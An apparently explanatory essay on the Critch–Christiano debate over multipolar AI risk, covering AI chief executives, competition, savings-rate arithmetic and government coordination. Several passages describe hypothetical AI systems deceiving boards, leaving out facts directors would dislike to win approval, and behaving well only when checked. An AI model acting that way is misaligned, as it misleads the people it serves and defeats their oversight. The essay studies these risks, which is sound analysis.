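Critch described the chief executive as aligned enough to keep the board "locally happy" with its decisions, given the competition it faced. Christiano answered that a system that does this while drifting further and further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He expected the same result if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine learning systems into these jobs.

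To illustrate his reasoning, suppose developers train an AI chief executive by rewarding it whenever directors approve its quarterly report. It will learn to produce reports that directors approve. It can do this by managing the company well, but also by leaving out whatever the directors would dislike and are unlikely to discover. The directors could be satisfied every quarter and still end up with a company they would not have wanted.

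Christiano compared the chief executive to a person who takes your belongings and won't return them when you ask. In his view, that person is not aligned with you if you can prevent this only by checking every day, which stops them from acting quickly on your behalf. Someone who does good things only when you can check, while understanding that their other actions will lead to your death, is not aligned with you either. He thought these were central examples of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

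If a board gave a human executive the same order, to double sales and stop asking for permission, she might cut corners on paperwork or sign some bad contracts. She would not contaminate the directors' drinking water, because she would know without a meeting that they did not want that. Critch's board gives up its means of catching mistakes, but this is fatal only if the chief executive needed those meetings to know that the board's survival mattered or to care about it.

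Christiano did not think alignment would solve every problem between companies, and he agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. But he denied that the companies in the stories were maximising profit in the usual sense, even shortsightedly, because their shareholders stop receiving real resources. He thought the obvious improvement would be for each company to benefit its shareholders, whether or not anyone reduced competition between companies.

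He also saw a tension with Critch's earlier view that companies would solve one-to-one alignment because they have strong incentives to. If that is true, it is strange that the shareholders do so badly. Critch answered that a system only has to reach a threshold of reliability before companies will use it. He thought that, by default, the threshold would be whether the system maintained or increased its own stakeholders' competitive advantage. A system could meet that threshold and still be unsafe in a world full of similar systems.

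Christiano and Critch both thought that companies might start using dangerous systems because the systems looked good enough. Christiano expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that seemed to do a good job, pleased the board and passed the best audits people could understand. He called that an alignment failure, while Critch thought the important fact was that competition had led everyone to accept too low a standard.

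### Alignment as yes-or-no or as a degree

Critch thought that part of the disagreement came from using "aligned" as a yes-or-no term. He preferred to treat alignment as a quantity that research can increase, or as a process that a system has undergone. Researchers will probably make systems more aligned without making any of them perfect, and he thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. He illustrated this by raising two numbers to the power of a million:

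$$1^{1{,}000{,}000} = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

Suppose an AI system has a 0.9999 probability of making each decision without a fatal error. Over a million decisions, it would make 100 fatal errors on average, and its chance of making none is practically zero. The same calculation applies to a million systems that each make one decision.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is alarming only if the errors are independent, any one of them is enough to cause the catastrophe, and nobody can correct them in time. The table shows how the result changes when these assumptions do. In every row, a given decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error.

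| Assumption about the errors | Chance of getting through a million decisions |
|---|---|
| Independent, all fatal, none corrected | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| The same, but people correct 99 percent of them in time | 37 percent |
| The same, but people correct 99.99 percent of them in time | 99 percent |
| All decisions share one flaw, which is either present everywhere or absent | 99.99 percent |

The third row also describes a world in which nobody corrects errors, but only one in 10,000 is fatal. Most business mistakes are not fatal. A company that buys too much steel, for example, loses some money and carries on. In the last row, identical systems are very likely to be safe, but if they fail, they all fail at once.

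The table also shows why check-ins matter so much in Critch's story. When a board cancels the meetings that catch 99.99 percent of fatal errors, the chance of getting through a million decisions falls from 99 percent to almost nothing, even though the system is no worse than before. Critch's claim that a highly aligned system can become dangerous without supervision is reasonable if its errors are independent and fatal, but he did not give evidence that they would be.

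The error rate might also change over time. Critch considered whether a system close enough to perfect alignment would tend to move closer. For example, a chief executive that wanted to serve its board would look for its own mistakes, report them and welcome corrections, so a small error would shrink. "Aligned" could then mean close enough for this to happen. Critch doubted that the range of such systems was very wide, or that anyone could define it without knowing how other people and companies would bargain.

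Christiano did not object to treating alignment as a matter of degree, and thought even a single number would be too simple to describe it. But he argued that the systems in the stories would score very badly, because they know they could do something much better for their principals and don't care. He considered the story dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

### When slightly misaligned systems compete

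Another commenter offered an example that separates these ideas better than the arithmetic does. In it, two AI systems are each mostly aligned, giving a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Their only stable way of dealing with each other is to compete ruthlessly, and the competition makes the Earth uninhabitable.

It may seem impossible for systems that give so much weight to human values to behave this way. A version with more systems shows how it could happen. Suppose there are 100 systems, and human welfare starts at 100 points. Any system can seize resources, which gives it 10 points of resources and costs humanity 1 point of welfare. For each system, seizing is worth

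$$0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.1$$

so it gains slightly, whatever the others do. If all 100 do it, human welfare falls to zero. Each system gains 1 from its own resources and loses 90 from the lost welfare, so by its own standards it is 89 points worse off than if they had all held back.

This is a bargaining failure among mostly aligned systems, the kind of case Critch wanted. But it also supports Christiano, because a fairly small improvement in alignment would prevent it. If the weight on resources were 0.05 instead of 0.1, seizing would be worth 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, and no system would do it. With these numbers, seizing is worthwhile only when the weight on resources exceeds one eleventh, about 9 percent.

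The original commenter doubted that well-designed systems would behave like this. If a system picked its strategy by predicting what a thoughtful human would approve of, it would not choose ruthless competition when humans would hate the result.

Suppose instead that the owners themselves have these preferences, and each gives a weight of 0.9 to everyone's welfare and 0.1 to their own wealth. A perfectly loyal system would then seize resources for its owner, and all 100 owners would end up much worse off. The objection that the systems are failing their owners would no longer apply, because each system would be aligned with its owner. This is the tragedy of the commons that Kosoy accepted as possible. The owners could still avoid this outcome if their systems warned them and helped them make an agreement, which is why warnings are so important in Christiano's version of the argument.

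### Three systems

The disagreement about the word "aligned" is easier to judge with a specific example. Suppose an automated cement maker pumps groundwater from beneath the town where its directors live. At the current rate of growth, the town's wells will be dry in ten years. The directors do not know this, and they would not want it to happen.

An AI chief executive might know that the wells will run dry but tell a director who asks that they are safe, because the truth would lead the board to restrict pumping. Both sides of the debate would call this system misaligned.

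Another company pumps 2 percent more groundwater each quarter without its directors noticing. Its reports to them on sales, costs and profits are accurate but don't mention groundwater, and the directors approve every one. After ten years the company is pumping about 2.2 times as much as at the start, although no single quarter's increase seemed important.

A different chief executive shows the directors when the wells will run dry and what it would cost to use less water. They reply that their competitors are not using less and tell it to carry on, so it does.

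| Chief executive | By Critch's usage | By Christiano's usage |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives the board | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Drifts unnoticed | Highly but imperfectly aligned, while the board remains satisfied | Misaligned, if it understands what the board would want |
| Warns, then obeys | Highly aligned, with the fault in the failure of the boards to agree | Aligned, if the warning was complete and it goes on trying to serve the board |

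Critch and Christiano differ most clearly over the system that drifts. Critch takes a satisfied board as a sign of fairly high alignment, and thinks the remaining error becomes dangerous because competition lets it grow. Christiano considers the board's satisfaction poor evidence of alignment, since the system kept the directors satisfied by leaving out what they most needed to know. But if the system did not understand that the wells were running dry, it would be aligned but incompetent under his own definition.

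Critch needs the version of the story in which the system warns its directors and then obeys them, which is harder for Christiano's side to dismiss. If the directors understand everything and still choose to continue, their chief executive has done what they asked, and the problem lies with the directors or with the competition they face.

But Critch's own chief executive combines the two. It warns the board only that its decisions will become less aligned, which is much vaguer than warning the directors that they will have no water. After the board accepts this, the chief executive drifts. Critch defended it because it gave a warning and obeyed, while Christiano condemned it for drifting. To avoid Christiano's objection, the chief executive would have to tell the directors that they were going to die, and they would have to order it to continue anyway.

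The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues showed that current AI systems do not always give such warnings. This is a reason not to assume that a useful system will give them, but it does not weaken the objection's second premise, which is about systems that are trying to do what their principals want.

### Share value and shareholders' interests

Christiano had asked how companies could lose the goal of benefiting shareholders. Eric Drexler, a researcher who had argued for thinking about advanced AI as a range of services instead of a single agent, asked in reply whether companies have that goal today. People widely expect a company to maximise its share value, which is different from benefiting its shareholders.

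He gave three examples. A company might raise its share price in a way that poisons its shareholders or their society. It might make its customers dependent on it and then exploit them, including customers who own its shares. Or it might gain by destroying a competitor in which its shareholders have also invested.

Suppose an investor owns 1 percent of each of two companies. One raises its value by $10 million with a campaign that wipes out the other, which was worth $50 million. The investor gains $100,000 on one holding and loses $500,000 on the other. The first company has succeeded as measured by its share price, but its shareholder is $400,000 poorer overall. Many investors own shares in competing companies, as this one does.

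The oil company BP is a real example. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. UNSW's *Little Value in Bankrupt Ideology of Share Price* (2011) points out that BP's pursuit of shareholder value was disastrous for any shareholder who also worked in the Gulf's fishing industry, or who owned shares in other oil companies that had to suspend operations there. It was disastrous even for people who cared only about their BP shares, if they held them until after the spill.

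Drexler's point fills a gap in Critch's stories. If boards never gave their automated companies the goal of benefiting shareholders, there is no need to explain how the companies lost it. An automated chief executive could pursue the share price as instructed and harm shareholders from its first day on the job.

This does not fully answer Christiano, though. By his definition, a system that pursues the share price while knowing that this will kill its principals is not trying to do what they want, whatever its instructions were. A human employee who understood that the instructions were a poor summary of the owners' wishes would say so. The difference between share value and shareholders' interests is therefore a reason to expect misaligned companies, and perhaps to change what boards ask for, rather than an example of aligned companies destroying their owners.

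The objection also covers only the people the systems work for. Critch observed that many people already feel used by their employers and other institutions. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serving some groups, such as capitalists and managers, better than others, such as ordinary workers. He thought the complaint was important but did not explain why companies would fail their shareholders. That distinction might be less reassuring to someone who owns no shares and has no AI system. Loyal companies could in principle neglect everyone except their owners, and the owners' wish to live would not prevent this. The objection applies to Critch's stories because the owners die in them too.

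### How much a check-in costs

One commenter suggested that the real disagreement might be about how difficult the check-ins are. If a single team can successfully complete a check-in in a couple of days, it is reasonable to say the system started only slightly misaligned. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the system, the system is much closer to Christiano's central case. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive company.

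Suppose training the chief executive took 1,000 people one year. If five people spend two days on a check-in, that is ten person-days, a negligible amount of work for the company. A check-in that required a fifth of the original effort would take 200 people a full year, and would amount to rebuilding a large part of the system rather than correcting it.

Even an inexpensive check-in with the board could be too slow. If suppliers choose a buyer within an hour, a company that waits two days for its board will lose every contract. But the board could instead review last week's decisions while the chief executive makes this week's, or require approval only for decisions that would be hard to reverse. Critch's story depends on even these lighter forms of supervision costing more than companies can afford, and he did not show that they would.

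The same commenter thought Critch's approach made most sense if people could stay safe through constant vigilance. In that scenario, the AI systems would honestly pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval that was not quite what people wanted, and institutions would keep correcting them. On this reading, Christiano thought it would nearly always be easier to remove the original cause of the misalignment, while Critch thought it would sometimes be more realistic to improve oversight and reduce the competitive pressure that weakens it.

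The purpose of a check-in matters as well as the time it takes. Directors may use the meeting to tell the chief executive something new, such as that they now care more about noise from the factory than about next year's profit. A loyal system that missed this meeting would make worse decisions, but it would still be trying to serve the board. Directors may also use the meeting to stop the system from doing things it already knows they would hate. If they need meetings for that, the chief executive is misaligned, even if the meetings are quick and always succeed. Early in the story, Critch's description fits either kind of meeting. By the end it fits only the second, because a chief executive capable of running an industry would already know that its directors want to be able to breathe.

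## Whether competition by itself wears away human values

Critch also made an argument that does not depend on any AI system failing the people it works for. In the comments on his post, he wrote that entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to win out over entities with other goals, such as "humans having good relationships with their children". If he was right, an automated company could serve its owners loyally and still lose to a rival run only for growth, because the rival can reinvest everything while the owners want to spend some of their company's earnings on their own lives.

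Christiano accepted that the advantage exists but thought it was tiny. He expected the pure accumulators to win "very, very slowly", because keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small share of such a productive economy's output.

### The savings-rate calculation

Christiano gave the example of a world where the average savings rate is 99 percent and yours is 95 percent. He wrote that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half.

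He did not show his working, and the answer depends on how saving turns into growth. The simplest assumption is that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. Let $G$ be the factor by which the average fortune grows, $\bar{s}$ the average savings rate and $s$ your own. Your fortune then grows by a factor of $G^{s/\bar{s}}$, so your share of the total changes by a factor of

$$G^{\,s/\bar{s}-1}$$

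With Christiano's numbers, this is $10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99-1} \approx 0.69$. You lose a little less than a third of your share.

Your share of the world's wealth shrinks more if you consume a fraction of all your wealth rather than just your income. Suppose everyone's wealth doubles in each round, after which the average person consumes 1 percent of it and you consume 5 percent. The world's wealth then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per round, and takes about 13.5 rounds to grow 10,000-fold. Each round multiplies your share by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so after 13.5 rounds it is about 0.57 of what it was. That is close to Christiano's figure, and a fairly small loss given that you consume five times as much of your wealth as the average person does.

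His reply fails for people who save much less. The table applies the first formula to several savings rates in a world where the average is 99 percent.

| Your savings rate | Your share of the world's wealth, compared with the start | Your own wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10,000 times |
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900 times |
| 50% | 0.01 | 105 times |
| 25% | 0.001 | 10 times |

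The last row matters because 25 percent is roughly the world's savings rate today, as Christiano mentioned. If people kept saving at that rate while automated companies saved 99 percent, people would become ten times richer but keep only a thousandth of their share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people keep plenty of purchasing power and their prosperity hides that they no longer decide what the economy does. This might also be unsafe, because someone who owns a thousandth of their former share could be very comfortable and still be unable to stop the other owners from ruining the air.

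But people's needs don't have to grow as fast as their wealth. Suppose a rival saves everything, while a community starts by consuming 10 percent of its income and then increases its consumption at half the rate that the rival's wealth grows. By the time the rival's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the community's consumption has grown 100-fold, and the community still owns about 80 percent of what it would have owned if it had consumed nothing. The loss stays small because consumption takes up a shrinking share of the community's income. Christiano made this point without the arithmetic, writing that a group could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life for a small fraction of its initial endowment.

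### Shulman on spending later

Christiano also cited an older argument of Shulman's about how much a civilisation gives up by preserving its values over very long periods. Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising the universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy people, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. One might expect the second to get nearly all of the universe.

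Shulman argued that the two would do about equally well, because the first civilisation can also spread at nearly top speed and create its happy people later. Its self-replicating probes need an extra instruction for what to do when they have nowhere further to go. A probe must already carry an enormous amount of technical knowledge, so the instruction might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After the faster civilisation had travelled 10 billion light years, the other would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the two civilisations would run out of new galaxies before such a small difference could add up to much.

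The economist Robin Hanson replied that this strategy needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. His answer assumes a demanding form of alignment, in which people can give a machine a purpose and rely on it, and on the machines it builds, to keep that purpose for billions of years. Christiano's reply also depended on alignment, since he thought competitive selection was too weak to matter unless one-to-one alignment turned out to be hard.

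Shulman's argument works best for values that can be satisfied later. People living through the rise of automated companies still need to eat, so the savings calculation is the better guide to their position.

### Who would save nearly everything

Few people save 99 percent of their income, but Critch's claim requires only that some do. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar idea with the economists Phil Trammell and Alex Imas, asking whether people or firms that value accumulation for its own sake will end up determining what the economy produces. Trammell thought that someone who never tires of having more capital would save more than other people and eventually own most of the wealth. He said such people have always existed, but their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

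Imas doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake. He thought they usually want to be admired, and that once they have enough they build libraries. He also pointed out that rich people have always eventually died, which stopped them from accumulating more. Patel answered that longer lives, or a trust designed to go on accumulating, would remove that check. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, gives another reason why the past may be a poor guide. Extra capital, such as hammers, used to lose value when there were too few workers to use it, which limited how far the rich could get ahead. Robots could remove that limit by doing the work.

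Trammell also mentioned that someone who wants the future to contain as many happy beings as possible would save just as much, because that person never has enough capital either. Competition of this kind therefore favours patience, and patient people can have all sorts of values. Christiano pressed Critch on this point when he asked why people who want power for its own sake should outcompete people who care about human flourishing but still invest their money to have more influence later.

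### What the calculation leaves out

The formula measures time by how much the economy grows. At 3 percent a year, the economy would take about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold. If it doubled every year, it would take about 13, so a process that is slow in Christiano's sense could still finish within one person's career.

The formula also ignores taxes, which Christiano said typically shift far more wealth toward low savers than the savings gap in his example shifts toward high savers. Suppose a government takes 10 percent of everyone's wealth at the end of each round in the doubling example and hands it out in proportion to each group's original share. A small group that saves 95 percent would then never fall below about 73 percent of its original share. Governments might cut taxes to attract companies, much as they relax their rules in version 1c of the production web, but Christiano thought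 low-tax countries would gain on the others even more slowly than high savers do.

War could change people's shares much faster than saving could. Christiano thought the usual rate of wartime expropriation would far outweigh the effects of tax competition. He expected any harm from differences in saving to come through a war between blocs that save at different rates, or through a race to claim resources in space that nobody securely owns. Ruthlessness may be an advantage in such conflicts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a group that values many human lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so extortion favours callous groups. This advantage does not depend on savings rates and could be much larger than the advantage from saving more.

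Critch thought the most important omission was the early period, when human supervision slows work down as well as using resources. He agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried that entities that cared only about power would quickly pull ahead early on, while people were failing to agree on limits.

By the same arithmetic, much depends on how long this period lasts. Suppose companies that wait for human approval grow at half the rate of companies that don't. While their rivals grow 10-fold, the supervised companies grow about 3.2-fold, so their size relative to those rivals falls to 32 percent of what it was. If the handicap lasted until the rivals had grown 10,000-fold, it would fall to 1 percent. Every check would slow down owners who could not trust their systems. Better one-to-one alignment would shorten the dangerous period, because owners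 who could trust their systems could drop most of the approvals without giving up what they wanted.

### Cultures A and B

When Christiano asked what advantage the power-seekers were supposed to have, Critch answered with another story. Two competing cultures, A and B, both have transformative AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ starts putting efficient business practices ahead of those values. The change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it.

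The subculture A′ gradually comes to dominate opinion in A, which becomes more productive, for example by developing fully automated companies. Eventually A is strong enough to threaten B, and by then A's leaders have little power over A′. B responds by letting a similar subculture, B′, grow. Critch wrote that each advantage is too small to alarm a regulator, but that the advantages add up over time. People who do not care about human survival gain power, and in the end they lose control of their own existence too.

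At least until the end, this story avoids the objection that the machines are failing their owners, because Critch specified that the technology of A′ is aligned with the members of A′ and that the members themselves are misaligned with humanity.

Christiano still wanted to know why A′ would win. If A′ was willing to use unreliable AI and B was not, the cause would be a failure of one-to-one alignment after all. If A′ invested more, the savings calculation showed that B could keep up while looking after its people. Critch replied that the easiest way for members of B to gain influence will often be to copy A′ or invest in it, which makes A′ more common. Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage once it was in that position, but asked what had made it worth copying in the first place.

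### Shared values and cheap coordination

Christiano himself suggested a possible answer, which Critch adopted, from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) observed that many industries favour large companies, yet companies stop growing at some point. One reason is that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have aims of their own, so a company must monitor them, and they may hide information from it or work against each other. A company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all of these costs and could grow much larger.

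Dai also mentioned the benefits of merging monopolies. Suppose one company has a monopoly on motors, which it makes for $20 each, and another has a monopoly on pumps, each of which needs one motor and nothing else. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 100 − *P* pumps. If each company sets its own price to maximise its own profit, the motor maker charges $60 and the pump maker charges $80. They sell 20 pumps and earn $1,200 between them. A merged company would count the motor at its $20 cost, lower the pump price to $60, sell 40 pumps and earn $1,600.

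Critch thought this was an important part of the production web. It fitted his view that companies can agree on production more easily than on protecting what people care about, because the parts of each culture that maximise production share that aim. Each part would seem to be doing what its own culture wanted by keeping up with the competition, but together the parts would overwhelm both cultures.

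But the argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* implies an advantage for unified values, whatever they are. In Dai's example, a company's AI workers are all loyal to one person, who might care a great deal about other people. The argument gives clearer reason to expect fewer, larger powers than to expect inhumane ones. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AI system, which is almost the opposite of a web of competing companies.

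Christiano objected that the companies in the web do not share an aim in the relevant sense, because each wants its own profit and influence. He asked Critch to suppose that the United States and China both have productive industries making widgets, a stand-in for any product. Critch seemed to be claiming that the two industries could coordinate with each other better than the two countries could. Christiano argued that an American company that gave its discoveries about making widgets to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them for as much as it could get, so competition would drive out companies that gave theirs away. He added that an industry that wanted to benefit the United States should also sell its discoveries.

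He made the same point about monopolies. In the example above, a motor maker selected for its own profit would charge $60, not $20. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, since the automated companies in his story negotiate quickly and creatively. He was right, because the motor maker could sell at $20 and the two companies could split the extra $400. However, this deal requires bargaining skill but not a shared wish to maximise production, so companies that served people well could make it too.

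Competitors do sometimes cooperate against everyone else, as the simulated vending-machine agents did when they agreed on prices. This gives Critch's argument some support. But a cartel raises profits by selling less, so it is an odd model for companies that expand production until their factories cover the Earth.

Christiano asked for one concrete form of cooperation that competition would reward and that would also let the production-maximisers overwhelm their own cultures. Critch did not give one in the thread. He repeated his concern that the parts of an institution best at bargaining with outsiders will be fast, simple ones that give less weight to human existence, and that these parts will grow until they take over. He then said he would try to gather the main confusions into a new post. Critch had not explained what gives A′ its first advantage, and neither he nor Christiano had estimated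 how much speed a company loses by keeping humans involved.

### Later models and experiments

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) tried to estimate how strong selection among AI systems could be. They modelled competing lineages of AI systems, where the members of a lineage share the same weights and infrastructure. An aligned system spends some of its resources helping humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. If helping reduces growth by 5 percent in each AI generation, and humans do nothing to favour the systems that help them, the aligned lineage's size relative to the self-directed lineage falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 percent, of its initial value after 50 generations, which the model treats as one human generation.

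The loss per round is almost the same as in Christiano's calculation, although this result looks much worse. Over 13.5 rounds, a 5 percent loss leaves 0.95^13.5, or almost exactly half. The results differ because of the number of rounds, which Christiano's calculation ties to economic growth. AI developers can replace one AI model with another many times while the economy grows very little. However, this result assumes that aligned systems give up the same fraction in every generation, so they cannot reduce that fraction as they become richer or put off their spending as Shulman proposed.

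Selection can also favour helping humans. Lo and Zhao assume that all the AI systems in a lineage may fail together, and that people can choose which ones to restore. If failures occur in 5 percent of generations, helping puts a system at a 10 percent disadvantage, and people restore only systems that helped them, the most successful lineage helps in half of its actions. Selection favours helping in this way only while AI systems need people to restore them and people can tell which systems helped.

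The change can also be slow enough to mislead people. In three simulations that begin when humans give up control, the average share of helpful actions was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation. In the long run it fell to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, the last of which is below the one third that the model requires for humans and AI to coexist. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to these levels. Lo and Zhao present such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of the costs and failure rates.

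*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. While AI systems need human partners, competition among them is good for people, because the systems bid against each other for human cooperation and so raise the human share. Once the systems no longer need people, human cooperation is worth nothing to them, however many systems there are. The problem may remain even if every system cares somewhat about humans, since each would prefer that another system support them.

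Competition may also favour loyal systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection made animals selfish and domineering because it rewarded survival, but that people select AI systems for being useful, which makes the systems submissive. This is plausible as long as people do the selecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise includes the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the pressures that determine which models spread. But in Critch's stories the companies come to sell mainly to each other, so their growth no longer depends on being useful to people. Even before that happens, buyers may reward systems that flatter them.

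*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed experimentally that what a market pays for can matter a great deal. The experiment used populations of 20 AI agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent earned 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic problem. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token (fragment of text) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions.

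Nobody told the agents about the payments or the bankruptcies. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that fined mistakes. It fell from 37 to 10 percent in the market that charged for text, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy ended at 67 percent, so the rewording alone does not explain the drop.

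The experiment supports Critch's view that competition can destroy something valuable even when no agent is trying to. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test whether a small cost would have the same effect. Agents in the second market wrote about 309 tokens per problem at first, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and would have used up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round. Being careful cost several times what an agent could spare, and customers could not refuse to pay for wrong answers. A company that spent 1 percent of its income on its owners' welfare would face far weaker selection.

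## Whether competent humans with aligned advisers would stop it

Even if competition favours companies that neglect people, governments could intervene before the damage became fatal. Shulman argued in the comments on Critch's post that they would, provided that AI systems were loyal and honest enough to warn them.

### Shulman's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. If one-to-one alignment works well enough that a leader's own AI will not lie about a coming extermination, very capable advisers will tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict or unregulated AI would kill them and everyone else.
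2. Those leaders want to survive, and will accept large costs to do so.
3. A handful of governments have the legal authority and the physical force to make companies and smaller countries stop.
4. Those governments are few enough to reach an agreement in time.

Shulman concluded that good one-to-one alignment "basically blocks the scenarios above".

Shulman supported the third and fourth premises with figures from early 2021. The United States produced more than $20 trillion a year, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan. China produced more than $14 trillion, and the whole world more than $130 trillion. By these numbers, the US-led bloc and China made up about 42 percent of the total. That is probably too low, because the world figure seems to be adjusted for price differences between countries and the others don't seem to be. At market exchange rates, the world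 produced about $85 trillion in 2020, which puts the two blocs' share at nearly two thirds. Shulman added that AI and computing were even more concentrated, with only a couple of leading chip firms.

These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought they could accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of everyone smaller. Within each country, aligned advisers would also help the government notice and suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it.

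He allowed that a few governments could no longer force a halt if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the superpowers could block them. Developers have copied each other quickly since 2023, which makes this possibility more worrying than it was in 2021. But most of the successful imitators have been well-funded companies in the United States and China, and those two governments could still make them stop.

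Shulman also conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking "gargantuan risks", even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. His claim was about stories like the production web, in which company boards compete and nobody chooses the catastrophe. He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it would lead people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. In his view, reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

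### What Critch's probabilities measure

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up control of their AI. Shulman did not give a number. Critch put at least a 10 percent chance on two or more cultures gradually reducing their control over their technology and its safety until humanity involuntarily went extinct this century. He put at most about a 3 percent chance on a unipolar takeover of the world. Both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

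Critch thought the multipolar disaster at least three times as likely as the unipolar one, but Shulman could accept both of his estimates. Shulman replied that an AI rebellion might well involve software from more than one company or country, for example because one party released a system that beat its rivals by avoiding the alignment tax. Such a disaster would count towards Critch's 10 percent, but it would also be a failure of one-to-one alignment. Critch did not estimate the chance of extinction in a world where one-to-one alignment worked, which is the estimate needed to show how much the two men disagreed.

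### Changes too gradual to cause alarm

Critch offered his story of cultures A and B as a direct alternative to Shulman's account. In Critch's story, the change is too subtle to bring the leaders together.

A regulator can miss a change that is small each year, even when the trend is obvious to anyone who looks at it. Climate scientists could project decades of warming from small annual changes. If a president asked an adviser much more capable than those scientists whether automation was leading the country to disaster, the adviser should be able to make a similar projection. For Critch's objection to succeed, the advisers must miss the trend too, or the leaders must hear about it and do nothing.

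Leaders might do nothing because nobody can tell them exactly where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people play a game in which everyone lost money if the group's combined contributions fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when players knew what it was, but almost all fell short when players knew only that it lay within a wide range. They fell short even though players could announce their plans in advance and everyone understood that a loss was coming. An honest adviser who said that the economy would become uncontrollable between 20 and 80 percent automation might likewise fail to get leaders to act.

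Shulman expected leaders to respond as they have to nuclear weapons, not climate change. A nuclear war would kill the leaders who started it within hours or weeks. Most of the harm from a country's carbon emissions falls on other countries and later generations, so cutting them requires a lot of altruism. Another commenter had independently made the same comparison, and argued that the many nuclear near misses are a hopeful sign, because there must be strong pressures against nuclear war if the world came so close so often without having one.

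The comparison is persuasive for a danger that is close and certain. The slower production web stories resemble climate change for most of their length, since the companies are making everyone richer and the harm is years away. They resemble a nuclear crisis only near the end, when stopping the companies would already mean a civil war. The argument therefore holds only if the advisers warn early and the leaders care about harm that may come after they have left office.

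*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* mentions an example by Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI. A businessman called Bob uses an AI system that makes his business thrive but will shape the distant future by its own values. Bob knows this and prefers it to a long human future in which his business does less well. A head of state with Bob's preferences could hear an honest warning and carry on. But a leader would have to be unusually indifferent to ignore a danger to their own children, and in a democracy the voters would have to be indifferent too.

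### The flash war

Critch's post also contains two short stories about war. Countries A and B each build AI systems that watch the other's weapons. In the first, each country sets its system to respond to any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second, humans watch the system's output and give the order to retaliate, but their public instructions require the same response, so a false report has the same result.

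Critch called these flash wars. He agreed that more reliable detectors would make them less likely, but thought deterring threats with threats was also an essential cause. The countries distrust each other and have no way to calm a crisis. A slow war would give peacemakers more time, though Critch thought it could still be fatal if both sides reluctantly kept building robots to kill each other's citizens until nobody was left.

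Something close to the second version nearly happened in 1983, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in introducing an interview with Paul Scharre. A Soviet warning system indicated to the officer Stanislav Petrov that the United States had fired five missiles. Protocol required him to report an attack, and doing so would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov decided that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

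A well-calibrated AI system might have reached the same conclusion. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. False alarms are a hundred times as common as attacks, so an alarm means only about a 1 percent chance of a real attack. A system that took this into account would wait for more evidence. But an enemy who knew that it would wait might hope to get away with a small first strike that looked like a false alarm. That gives each country a reason to make retaliation automatic, which would keep its own adviser from preventing a mistake.

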